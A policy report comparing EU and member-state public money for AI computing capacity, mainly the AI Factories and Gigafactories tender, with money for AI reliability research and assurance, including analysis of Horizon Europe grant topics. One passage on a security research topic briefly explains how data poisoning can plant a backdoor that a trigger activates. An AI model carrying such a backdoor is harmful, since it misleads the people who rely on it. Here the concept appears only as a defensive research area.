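# European public money for AI capacity and for research on AI reliability

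## What is being compared and how European AI money is counted

The European Union (EU) and its member states spend public money on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to get more computing power, more models built in Europe and more firms using them. As far as the records show, they spend much less on work to find out whether AI systems do what they are meant to do. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running AI models. Public support for them totals up to €10 billion in EU and national money, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). A year earlier the Commission's AI Office had advertised a contract for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do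 many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. That tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

The two sums cover different things. The €10 billion is an upper limit on combined EU and national spending over multiple years, and it will buy computing time in centres that industry mostly pays for. The €9.08 million is the advertised price of outside expertise for enforcing a law, and experts cost less than tens of thousands of processors, however important a government considers either. The first sum is about 1,100 times the second, but that ratio is a poor measure of how Europe weighs growth in AI against reliability.

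The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose models. It allows the AI Office to monitor and evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict a model's availability, according to the tender notice that lrvalstybe.lt reprinted as *Belgija*.

### Capacity, reliability research and assurance

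Capacity spending is public money for building, running or adopting AI at larger scale. Examples include buying a supercomputer with AI processors and funding the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network where firms get expert help with digital technology.

Reliability research is technical research on whether and when an AI system does what it is meant to do. It includes work on robustness, such as measuring how much a model's answers get worse when its inputs differ from its training data. It also includes work on interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations why it produced a given output.

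Assurance means producing evidence that a system is reliable, in a form others can check. This work is done by outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities and by committees that write the technical standards auditors apply to products. Testers depend on methods that researchers develop, but the two are often funded differently, with research groups applying for grants and authorities buying the tests they need.

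Some spending is hard to sort this way. Researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe can apply for time on the EU's shared supercomputers, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. If a university group uses one of these machines to study why language models give false answers, the machine's price is still capacity spending, because it would have cost the same without the group. The hours the group receives are an in-kind contribution to reliability research, and valuing them requires a record of who received how much time and for what.

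A grant for "trustworthy" medical AI raises a different difficulty, because the term is so broad. The European Commission (2024), replying to a critical report by the EU's auditors, described its research on trustworthy AI as work towards accuracy, robustness, reliability, safety, security and transparency. A hospital consortium with such a grant might spend most of it on collecting scans and training a diagnostic tool, which is application development and counts as capacity. It might spend the rest on testing whether the tool still works with another hospital's scanners, which is reliability research. Working out the proportions requires a breakdown of the project's budget, because the title doesn't show them.

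The Commission's reply also mentioned compliance support for innovators. A help desk that tells a start-up which duties of the AI Act apply to its product makes it cheaper to bring AI to market but produces no evidence on whether the product works, so it fits better under capacity spending. If the desk's staff also tested the product and gave the results to a regulator, that testing would be assurance. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies try out AI products before selling them, could belong to either category. The Commission presents them as infrastructure for innovation, but a trial there could produce evidence that a buyer might want to see.

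### How the EU pays for AI

Most EU money for AI comes from the long-term budget, a seven-year plan that caps what each programme may spend. The current plan runs from 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe, the research and innovation programme, is one of the two programmes that matter most here. It pays mainly through grants. It has no budget line for AI and funds AI projects throughout, most often in the part that covers digital technology, industry and space. It also includes the European Innovation Council, which gives start-ups grants and buys shares in them.

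The Digital Europe Programme pays for digital infrastructure and deployment, and has a dedicated AI objective. It provides the EU money for the innovation hubs and testing facilities. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), a post on a company's news blog, reports that it also funds the €9.08 million risk tender. If that is right, one programme pays for both capacity and assurance, and its total doesn't show how much goes to each. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) puts the Commission's planned AI funding at €7 billion for the two programmes together over 2021–2027.

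A separate body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), funds computing power. The EU set it up in 2018 to buy and run supercomputers with pooled money from the EU and the participating states. Its remit has since grown to include the AI Factories, which are centres built around supercomputers that offer firms and researchers computing time and support. It expanded again in January 2026 to include the Gigafactories. The EU's share of the money comes from Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and a programme for digital networks.

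National governments usually have to match EU funding. For an AI Factories call that opened in 2024, EUbusiness reported an EU contribution of close to €1 billion and an equal amount from the member states. For the Gigafactories, each state commits to financing its share of any site selected on its territory, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. However, some of the money counted as national can come from the EU. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a report for the think tank Open Future, point out that a member state may cover its share of an AI Factory with money from the EU's regional funds or post-pandemic recovery fund.

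Through InvestEU, the EU guarantees part of the losses on certain loans and investments, so that a public bank can finance more companies or ones it would otherwise consider too risky. The EU sets aside in its budget a fraction of the sum that reaches companies. In January 2024 the Commission forecast that €100 million of public money for AI start-ups through InvestEU would draw in a further €1 billion from other investors.

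The largest partner in InvestEU is the European Investment Bank (EIB), which the member states own. It raises most of its funds by selling bonds, and borrowers repay their loans, so a loan of €100 million costs the public far less than a grant of the same size. Its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund, puts money into venture capital funds, which choose the companies to invest in. Through its innovation platform, TechEU, the EIB plans €70 billion of financing for 2025 to 2027, with AI as one priority among several. It is unclear how much of this will go to AI, and counting the whole sum would overstate AI funding.

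### Five kinds of figure

Announcements about AI funding mix very different kinds of figures. The table gives one example of each. The commitment figure comes from the European Commission, and the others come from Warso and Keseru.

| Kind of figure | What it is | Example | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation target | A political goal for total investment, mostly private | €200 billion, InvestAI initiative, February 2025 | Private investors for about three quarters, public institutions for the rest |
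| Ceiling | The most that a public body may spend | €4.12 billion for EuroHPC, regulation of January 2026 | EU budget |
| Commitment | Public money legally reserved for a purpose | Over €440 million for companies developing or using AI, European Innovation Council, 2021–2023 | EU budget |
| Payment | Money that has left the public account | A grant instalment from Digital Europe's "Artificial Intelligence" budget line | EU budget |
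| Private pledge | A promise by companies or investors | €150 billion, European AI Champions Initiative, February 2025 | Companies and investors |

The €200 billion target includes the €150 billion that the AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies and international investors, had already pledged. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen added €50 billion of public money to that pledge and announced the total in Paris. The companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, and Warso and Keseru read the €150 billion as contingent on lighter regulation. When they finished their report, neither the companies nor the Commission had published details of how the money would be distributed.

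Even specialists have trouble keeping these categories apart. Warso and Keseru explain that the €4.12 billion is a ceiling on the EU's entire contribution to EuroHPC, including the Gigafactories, but in their conclusions they call it a legally committed part of the €200 billion. A ceiling allows spending up to that amount but doesn't commit the money. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) put the firm EU commitment to the Gigafactories at around €1 billion, with any further EU money dependent on a long-term budget that member states had not yet agreed. The table's example of a commitment is not entirely firm either, because the Commission's €440 million includes share purchases that it describes as "proposed".

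Differences in the period covered make figures as hard to compare as differences in status do. Warso and Keseru call the €200 billion a tenfold increase on the EU's 2018 ambition. The European Court of Auditors records that ambition as €20 billion in total for 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year for a decade. The €200 billion is therefore ten times the 2018–2020 total, or ten times a single year of the later target, but it is equal to the target for the whole decade.

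The same funding can also be announced more than once. In 2018 the Commission set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe over 2021–2027. Warso and Keseru found the same figure, from the same programmes, presented years later as a new milestone of the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan for getting industry to use AI. Because EuroHPC also draws on those programmes, adding its budget to the programmes' AI spending counts some of the money twice.

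### Spending without an AI label

Better arithmetic would fix some of these problems, but not the central one in Warso and Keseru's June 2026 report, which found no consistent EU-wide method for tagging spending as AI spending. The report examined the databases in which EU institutions record their spending, checking what each covers and whether outsiders can download it.

Horizon Europe identifies its AI projects best. Software sorts projects by scientific field, including AI, and staff review the results. The Commission's general database of payments and beneficiaries shows "Artificial Intelligence" only where a Digital Europe budget line has that name. The European Investment Fund labels some of the venture funds it backs as AI funds, but a fund can have several labels. The EIB's project list has no AI category, so researchers have to search the descriptions for keywords.

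The gap is widest in the cohesion funds, through which the EU supports poorer and changing regions. National and regional authorities choose the projects and report each one under a code set by EU law. None of the codes is specific to AI. If a region helps a factory install an AI inspection system, it will report the grant under a broader heading for digital technology or innovation, and the records won't distinguish it from other digital projects.

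Loans and investments are also hard to trace to their final recipients. The EIB often lends to commercial banks, which lend the money on to smaller companies. It names the banks but not the companies. The European Investment Fund names the companies that its InvestEU venture funds have backed, but doesn't give the amounts or say which fund invested in which company.

As a remedy, the auditors had asked in 2024 for a common framework for tagging AI support across all EU spending. The Commission refused, citing cost and burden, and according to Warso and Keseru, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, backed the refusal that November. The Council did agree with the auditors that measurable performance targets were needed, provided that these put no extra burden on beneficiaries or member states.

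*EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (Science|Business, 2024) reported the auditors' conclusion that the EU underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe started late. The auditors also lacked an "accurate overview" of the projects. The Commission held that it already had enough information, telling the auditors that it tags AI across all Horizon Europe projects. It also said it had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in Horizon Europe and Digital Europe calls in 2021–2022, well above its aim of €1 billion a year. The two sides may disagree because they counted different things, since money offered in a call is not the same as money spent. An outsider cannot settle the disagreement without a shared definition of an AI project.

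Nobody can therefore calculate the EU's total spending on AI from its own records, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has had to estimate AI investment indirectly from economic, patent and education statistics. Nor can anyone calculate what share goes to reliability research or assurance, or tell whether it is rising. The auditors' tag would give the total but not the share, because a supercomputer and a study of why models fail would both be labelled "AI". Separating them would require a second label recording what the money is for.

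Named programmes can still be compared if their figures have the same status and cover the same years. Warso and Keseru think rough estimates by area, such as computing infrastructure or research, are also possible, though they left out what member states spend from their own budgets. Gaps in the data probably bias the count as well. Research grants, which fund most reliability research, have the fullest public records, while records are thinnest for regional funds, guarantees and loans, which mainly help companies build, buy or sell technology. Spending missing from the public record is therefore more likely to be for capacity, and a count based on visible programmes probably overstates the share that goes to reliability. Some reliability work is surely funded by grants with other titles, which would make the count understate that share, but the records don't show which error is larger.

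## Computing power: the AI Factories and Gigafactories

The EU's plans for AI computing power grew gradually from a general investment goal in 2018 to a tender for up to seven very large computing centres in 2026. The 2018 goal of €20 billion a year covered public and private investment in AI of every kind. Public money for the computers comes mostly through EuroHPC. *AI Gigafactories Info session* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders, gives EuroHPC's EU budget as €2.1 billion from Digital Europe, €1.7 billion from Horizon Europe and €300 million from the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for networks. The total of €4.1 billion is in line with the ceiling in the January 2026 regulation.

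With matching national money, the total is about €8.2 billion. The Commission has used a rounder figure of €10 billion for EU and national investment in supercomputing and AI Factories over 2021–2027, and the difference may be national spending beyond the required match. The €10 billion on offer for the Gigafactories is a different sum, and most of it would come after 2027. But the first €1 billion of EU money for them falls under the same EuroHPC ceiling, so adding the two €10 billion figures could count some money twice.

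The AI Factories are smaller. According to EuroHPC's slides, the investment in them is €2.6 billion, for 19 Factories in 16 countries and 13 "antennas", smaller sites linked to a Factory. That is less than €140 million per Factory. The most powerful one uses JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an older AI chip that EuroHPC uses as its unit of measurement. In November 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told reporters that some of the Factories were running and others were still under construction, according to DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

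### InvestAI

InvestAI, announced in February 2025, had a target of €200 billion, far more than the sums previously under discussion. The Commission said at the time that its initial contribution to the €50 billion public part would come from existing programmes with a digital component, such as Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, and that member states could add money from their cohesion funds. The announcement therefore did not itself increase the EU budget.

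InvestAI included a new €20 billion fund for up to five Gigafactories, according to Orru (2025), in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. By July 2026 the plan was for up to seven sites, with €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* describes this as a cut in the Commission's planned investment from €20 billion to €10 billion, which is right only if the whole original fund was to be public money. If the fund included private investment, the planned total has instead grown from €20 billion to at least €30 billion.

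### The sums in the July 2026 call

Consortia can bid to build a medium or a large site, each in two phases. The table gives the minimum sizes and maximum EU contributions set in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with totals for all seven sites. Processor counts are in H100 equivalents.

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
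| Processors, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase two | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| EU money, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |
| With equal national money | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

The contracts will bind the EU only to the €1 billion for phase one. The €4 billion for phase two depends on the 2028–2034 budget, a successor to EuroHPC, yearly budget decisions and the consortia meeting their contractual obligations. The EU does not yet owe even the €1 billion, because EuroHPC still has to choose the winners and sign the contracts.

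The money committed so far is for sites too small to be Gigafactories. EuroHPC defines a Gigafactory as having at least 75,000 processors, but in phase one a medium site needs only 25,000, about as many as JUPITER already has, and a large site needs 40,000. If the next budget contains no money for phase two and the consortia don't expand on their own, the EU will have helped to create up to seven centres, each roughly one or two times the size of its best AI Factory. That would still be a big increase in computing power, but the centres would be smaller than the Gigafactories the Commission announced.

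The national half of the funding is not guaranteed. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, The Brussels Times reported. Their financial commitments were only indicative when the call opened, and EuroHPC planned for them to become binding six weeks before bidding closed. According to EuroHPC JU, if no site on a state's territory wins, that state's commitment lapses and it transfers no money, though it may choose to support a site elsewhere. EuroHPC therefore can't simply share out the €5 billion of national money among the best bids.

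A further limit makes it unlikely that the EU will spend the full €5 billion. Its contribution to a site cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium invests in computing equipment, so the consortium for a large site would have to invest about €5.9 billion in equipment alone to receive €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a Gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion in total. If a large site cost €5 billion and the consortium spent all of it on equipment, the EU could contribute at most €850 million. Three such sites and four medium ones at their maximum would receive €4.55 billion from the EU. The actual total would be lower because part of the investment would go to buildings and power connections.

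With an equal national contribution, public buyers can cover up to 34% of the equipment cost, which is the "one third" in EuroHPC's slides. They cover a smaller share of the total project cost, because the consortium pays for the building, site preparation, utilities and running costs. Governments can also invest directly. Spain has authorised €719 million for a 48% stake in the company behind its bid, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This appears to be separate from its purchase of computing time. If other governments do the same, part of the €20 billion that the Commission expects from private investors will also be public money.

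### What the public money buys

The EU and the member states will pay for computing time but won't own the machines. Payments begin once a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, which can be up to 18 months after the contract is signed. They continue for five years. A consortium has to raise the money for construction before then. EuroHPC calls the public buyers an "anchor customer", a large buyer that signs up early and for a long period so that banks and investors see less risk.

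The purchase includes processors and three layers of services. The bottom layer gives expert users direct access to the machines and the software that distributes work across them. The middle layer adds ready-made tools for training and adapting models. The top layer offers finished models and applications, such as translation or document analysis, to public bodies and small companies without AI specialists. For medium sites, the first contract splits the time equally between the two lower layers and the top layer. For large sites, the split is 60 to 40. The buyers can change the proportions in later contracts.

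Almost all of this computing will run on American chips. Virkkunen said in December 2025 that Europe could not yet make the processors the Gigafactories need, Orru reported. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to EuroHPC's slides, consortia that buy American processors must comply with any restrictions the United States places on their use.

According to EuroHPC JU, the AI Factories and Gigafactories will serve researchers, public bodies and businesses, especially start-ups and smaller companies. Users can be public or private but must be resident in a country that takes part in EuroHPC. The public buyers may allocate their computing time to these users or resell it. The consortium sells the remaining capacity to its own customers, but they can be based outside those countries.

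Each site must screen its users, including those who reach it through another company's cloud service. If an agreement with an organisation from outside the EU might raise security or strategic concerns, a body made up of the Commission and the funding states must approve it first. The screening mainly covers who the user is and whether its access could harm the Union's interests. It could exclude a hostile government's contractor, for example, but it does not cover how well developers test their models before release.

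A research group that needs a very large number of processors at once may have to wait. Public users' jobs will run alongside those of commercial customers, and the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide a single large block of processors when the public buyers ask for one. This would affect a team training a large European language model, or retraining one repeatedly to find out which training data made it unreliable.

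### Safety and reliability in the tender

Descriptions of the Gigafactories often use terms related to reliability. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* calls the plan the world's largest public-private partnership for developing trustworthy AI. The aim is to develop AI with technologies that meet EU standards "on data protection, safety, security, and ethics", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

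EuroHPC's tender requires a Gigafactory to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI" and asks bidders for three assurances. Data in the core system must stay within the EU's legal boundaries, the site must operate under EU or national jurisdiction, and organisations from outside the EU must not be able to interfere with it. These demands are sensible for a hospital or ministry that wants to keep its data from foreign authorities, but they concern control of the building and the data. A model trained at a site that meets all three could still give wrong answers. The project must also comply with the AI Act, but that law applies to AI providers in the EU whether or not they use a publicly funded computer.

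The award criteria follow the same priorities. In the first part of the evaluation, technical quality counts for 40% of the score, impact for 20% and financial feasibility for 40%, and a bid needs at least 60 out of 100 points to advance. EuroHPC then combines this score with the scale and services of the site and the price of its computing time. The slides from June 2026 list 12 criteria for the first part, including the work plan, supply chain security, energy efficiency and the effect on European competitiveness. None is specifically about reliability research or model testing. "Trustworthiness" appears once, in brackets, as an aspect of service quality alongside cybersecurity.

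The slides were preliminary, and evaluators could still give credit for reliability work under one of the broader criteria, such as impact on the European AI ecosystem. But they may not be well placed to judge it. EuroHPC planned to recruit technical evaluators with experience in designing and running large AI computing centres, a thorough understanding of AI processors and training, and knowledge of how to measure the performance of large machines. People with that background may never have tested a model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour.

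The tender comes closest to paying for assurance in the top layer of services, which includes "guardrails" (controls meant to stop a model producing harmful or unlawful output) and auditing tools for checking compliance with laws such as the AI Act. A town council that rented a model through a Gigafactory could use these tools to document how the model performs. However, the required split fixes only the share of time for the whole layer, so nearly all of that time could go to translation and document analysis.

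The split also sets aside no time for reliability research, because it divides the purchase by type of service, not by purpose. A team studying why models fail would presumably request time in the same way as a company building a chatbot. The EU and the member states have the right to decide who receives the time they buy, so they could later give a share to reliability researchers without reopening the contracts, though those hours would then be unavailable to other users.

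### Moving deadlines

The Commission first intended to launch the Gigafactory call in December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026 because officials were still working on the legal framework. The call opened on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November.

On 22 October Infobae reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. Citing sources consulted by the news agency Europa Press, it also reported that no bids had arrived. The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for complicated contracts often submit at the last moment. The Spanish consortium hadn't submitted its bid either, although the Spanish government had already authorised hundreds of millions of euros for it.

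Two weeks later EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons it also discarded every draft and finished bid in its system, so any consortium that had started would have to enter its bid again. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the planned Czech bid at the company České Radiokomunikace, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay didn't look very professional.

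The call was therefore still open after 12 November, and there was no final number of bids. On 9 November Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable", according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said that member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts for projects worth billions, and she hoped that the projects could start within a year. According to DN, she said the larger projects were still on track. But by the end of the month the deadline for large sites had moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. On 24 November, EuroHPC's call page had still listed 3 December as the deadline.

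The delay matters more than usual because all of the firm EU money comes from a budget that ends in December 2027. EuroHPC's June timetable allowed roughly two months between the deadline and the signing of contracts. At that pace, the medium sites could sign in about April 2027 and would have to be running by about October 2028. Signing in April would leave about eight months before the budget ends, but several more postponements like those of autumn 2026 would use up that time.

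### The dispute over demand

Some prospective bidders doubt that enough customers will want the computing time. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's report, cites three participants in the application process who say that early enthusiasm has turned into scepticism about the business model. Industry experts in the same report say that very few companies are willing to rent computing power to train their own models, and estimate that about 30% of current demand is for training and 70% for using finished models. They also object that the public contribution is uncertain and covers only part of the costs.

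The sources are unnamed and the account is second-hand. Companies preparing a bid also have a reason to sound pessimistic in public, since doubts about the business case might persuade governments to pay more. But EuroHPC's terms support the complaint about public money. A bidder must plan for 75,000 or 100,000 processors, while the public buyers have promised to pay only for time on the first 25,000 or 40,000. A bank considering a loan for the whole project would have to treat most of the public revenue as uncertain.

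The tender for medium sites divides only the computing time that public authorities buy, and it divides that time equally between layers of service. Customers of the middle layer can also run finished models there, so the split doesn't oblige a consortium to keep half its processors for training. The experts seem to misunderstand this when they also complain that the technical requirements divide computing resources equally between training models and using them, which they say doesn't fit a market where use dominates.

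Virkkunen has publicly answered doubts about the plan by pointing to the interest it attracted. She told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had expected four or five proposals when it asked for expressions of interest in 2025, and received 77, for 60 locations. At the launch of the call she described access to computing power on this scale as "a strategic necessity for Europe". The proposals show that many companies and regions would like to host a subsidised computing centre, but they are little evidence of how many customers will rent the capacity. They came from would-be builders, more than a year before the terms of the tender were known.

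České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts of capacity from the planned Czech site, according to Lupa.cz. A medium site needs only 15 to 30 megawatts in phase one, so these two companies might fill most of it if the agreements lead to firm purchases. However, interest from two customers in one site falls far short of showing demand for seven sites. Multiverse is also a shareholder in the Spanish bid, so it may not need as much capacity in both countries.

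EuroHPC has tried to use the tender to protect itself against weak demand. Independent financial institutions will examine each business plan, and a bid that can't show how it will cover its costs will lose many of the 40 points for financial feasibility. Consortia can also fill their sites early on by renting capacity to large international cloud companies. Those companies don't have to meet the EU's conditions on sovereignty and data location for their share, but their users must still pass the security screening. Bidders must show how they would later attract a wider range of European customers. If those customers are slow to arrive, a Gigafactory could stay in business by selling much of its capacity to the foreign cloud providers that the plan is supposed to make Europe less dependent on.

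## EU research grants labelled "trustworthy AI"

Reliability researchers need money as well as free computing time, and the EU provides it mainly through research grants. It often describes the AI research it funds as "trustworthy". Two calls for proposals that opened in January 2026 offered €307.3 million, but none of their topics was mainly about reliability. Four AI topics worth €98 million allowed reliability research, and how much of that money it gets will depend on which projects win.

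### AI grants since 2021

The European Court of Auditors found that the AI grants the EU signed in 2021 and 2022 came to about €1.0 billion from Horizon Europe, €0.2 billion from Digital Europe and €0.2 billion from Horizon 2020, the previous research programme. To identify AI grants, the auditors searched project titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". The total may be too low, because this search would miss a project on robust vision for delivery robots, for example, if its title contained none of the terms. The Commission's much higher figure for those years counts money offered in calls rather than grants signed.

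Research Commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva has cited €1.6 billion for AI in a Horizon Europe work programme, according to HaDEA, the Commission agency that manages many of the EU's digital research grants. That is more than the auditors found in Horizon Europe's first two years, but she was describing planned spending and may have used a broader definition of AI.

Digital Europe set aside €2.1 billion for its AI objective over seven years. According to the auditors, €576 million of that went into the first work programme, for 2021–2022. This included €437 million for data spaces, where organisations in one field share data, €110 million for testing facilities, and €29 million for an online library of AI tools. All of this except the testing facilities is capacity spending.

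Horizon Europe has €14 billion for projects of every kind in 2026 and 2027, according to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital research funding. About €678 million of this is for digital topics connected with the programme's industrial research. Another €90 million is for a call on AI in science, which mostly means helping researchers in other fields use AI. None of these totals shows reliability separately, so the only way to estimate its share is to go through the topics.

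### The January 2026 calls

The larger of the two January calls offered €221.8 million. *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), described it as focused on trustworthy AI services and innovative data services. CADE's *European Commission allocates €307 million to AI and digital technologies* also listed trustworthy AI first among what the money would support.

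The label "trustworthy AI" comes from a heading in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), which groups research topics into "destinations". One destination covers infrastructure for "data-services and trustworthy artificial intelligence services". Three topics in the €221.8 million call, worth €71 million in total, belong to it. Two of them, worth €24.5 million, fund open-source internet software. The third, worth €46.5 million, funds tools that manage data and automate compliance with regulations. The other €150.8 million falls under destinations for strategic autonomy and "human-centric innovation".

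Across both calls, €111.8 million is for topics that are not mainly about AI. Virtual worlds get €46.8 million, open-source internet software €24.5 million, materials for sensors €22.5 million and quantum technology €13 million. Most of the remaining €5 million is for coordinating research on photonics, or light-based technology.

That leaves €195.5 million for seven topics on AI, robotics and data. The table sorts them using the work programme's budgets and the expected results in *Destination 3*, a set of briefing notes on the 2026 topics. "Mixed" means a project could include reliability research but would also have to do other work.

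| Topic | EU money (€ million) | Expected results | Category and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to and use of data | 46.5 | Automated data handling and legal compliance; better real and synthetic data | Capacity: makes data easier to use |
| Generative AI for industry | 45 | Technical progress and wider use in aerospace, drug development or telecoms | Capacity: application development and adoption |
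| AI agents | 38 | More autonomous, robust and reliable agents; agents that work together | Mixed: reliability is one aim among several |
| Robotics platforms | 25 | Flexible, safe robots that work alongside people | Mixed: robot design with some safety work |
| Robotics for manufacturing | 18 | New robot skills; evaluation metrics and success criteria | Mixed: skills development with some evaluation |
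| Network of AI laboratories (RAISE pilot) | 17 | A shared agenda for basic AI research | Mixed: the laboratories propose the agenda |
| Digital models of towns for disaster warning | 6 | AI models that predict damage from floods and other disasters | Capacity: application development |

The data topic is most closely linked to the phrase "trustworthy AI", but it is also one of the least suitable for reliability research. The EU grades projects by technology readiness level, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system in normal use. *Destination 3* says the Commission does not want theoretical or research projects on this topic, or any project that would end below level 8. A team studying why language models misread contracts would therefore have little chance of funding, though a company with a nearly finished contract-checking tool might do well.

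The agents topic is the hardest to classify. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human guidance. One expected result in the briefing notes is improved "autonomy, robustness and reliability" through better planning, memory and reasoning. The four suggested research areas are planning, memory, the use of external tools in tasks that require accuracy, and cooperation between agents.

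Work in any of these areas could make agents fail less often. For example, an agent that uses a calculator for arithmetic will probably make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't. But reliability researchers also have to find out which mistakes remain, what triggers them and whether a user could notice them in time. The topic text on CORDIS, the EU's research database, requires every project to measure its progress with indicators and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A team could meet this requirement by raising its agent's average score without studying the remaining failures.

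The robotics topics raise a similar problem. For the €25 million topic, *Destination 3* warns against proposals that fail to demonstrate improvements in "speed, precision, or reliability". A team could apparently meet this requirement by making a robot faster but no more reliable. The manufacturing topic calls for a clear evaluation method, mainly to choose the winners of a multi-stage competition that its project must run. Other researchers might also find the method useful.

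No topic in these calls is devoted solely to reliability, so counting only such topics puts reliability's share of the AI money at zero. Counting all the money for the four mixed topics gives an upper limit of €98 million, or half. Excluding the data topic, which is only partly about AI, from the total would raise the upper limit to about two thirds. Both limits are far too high, because they count the design of robot arms as reliability research.

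A more plausible guess is that a quarter of the mixed money will go to reliability research, since one of the four research areas suggested for agents is explicitly about accuracy and reliability. That would be about €25 million, which is an eighth of the AI money, 8% of the two calls' total budget, and about half of what the calls offer for virtual worlds. The calls closed on 15 April 2026, and the winners' detailed budgets could show that this guess is too high or too low.

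### Reliability topics in other calls

Some Horizon Europe topics outside the January calls are clearly about reliability. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* describes a 2025 topic on developing new ways to evaluate general-purpose models. Such methods could help both companies and regulators, because a test for dangerous abilities is of little use if a small change in wording changes the result.

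Another example is a 2026 topic in the civil security part of the programme, *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*. It covers methods to detect and limit deliberate manipulation, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into a model's training data. This can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The topic fits the definition of reliability research well, but it leaves out most accidental failures.

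A count based on the January calls therefore understates Horizon Europe's total spending on reliability. But neither of the two calls has a topic dedicated to reliability, although they were publicised largely as support for trustworthy AI.

The next large digital call, with €272 million, was due to open in November 2026. Its biggest topic offers €44 million to a single project for developing "frontier AI solutions that are safe and computationally efficient". Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. This is the only topic in the call with "safe" in its title, but it also covers building models and reducing the computing power they need. A consortium could spend much of the €44 million on finding out how such a model fails, or only a small part once the model is finished. The choice matters more than usual because the topic will not fund a second project that could make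 up for a weak plan.

### What the funded projects do

The EU has funded some research groups specifically to work on safe AI. The best-known example is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), one of the EU's networks of excellence, which connect leading laboratories. According to the Court of Auditors, ELSA had a grant of €7.4 million for 2022–2025. This was the smallest grant among the four Horizon Europe networks on the auditors' list, as the other three each received between €10.7 million and €11.3 million.

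The auditors list nine grants for these networks since 2020, worth €90.4 million in total, including €2 million for coordination. The share that counts as reliability research depends heavily on how one reads the titles. ELSA and an earlier network on trustworthy AI called TAILOR together received €19.4 million, or 21%. Two more networks combine trustworthy AI with other aims. ENFIELD also works on reducing AI's environmental impact, and dAIEDGE on running AI efficiently on local devices instead of in data centres. Including them raises the share to 46%.

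HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes six smaller projects, which the agency invited to a workshop on robust and trustworthy AI. TRUMAN, the closest of these to reliability research, develops protection against attacks on an AI system's security, privacy or fairness. Its researchers look at every stage from data collection to deployment, because a defence at one stage may not stop an attack at another. For instance, filtering users' questions to a finished model does not fix corrupted training data. The researchers plan to try their methods in marketing, IT security, finance and healthcare.

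FAITH is developing a way to assess how trustworthy an AI system is, from data preparation to use and monitoring. Its researchers want to apply lessons from one sector to another through a two-phase evaluation, with trials in seven fields including robotics, education and healthcare. This is reliability research, and it could lead to assurance if outside auditors could repeat the assessments and get the same results. Comparing such different fields will be the difficult part, because an error rate that is acceptable in a system that recommends news articles could be disastrous in one that controls a robot.

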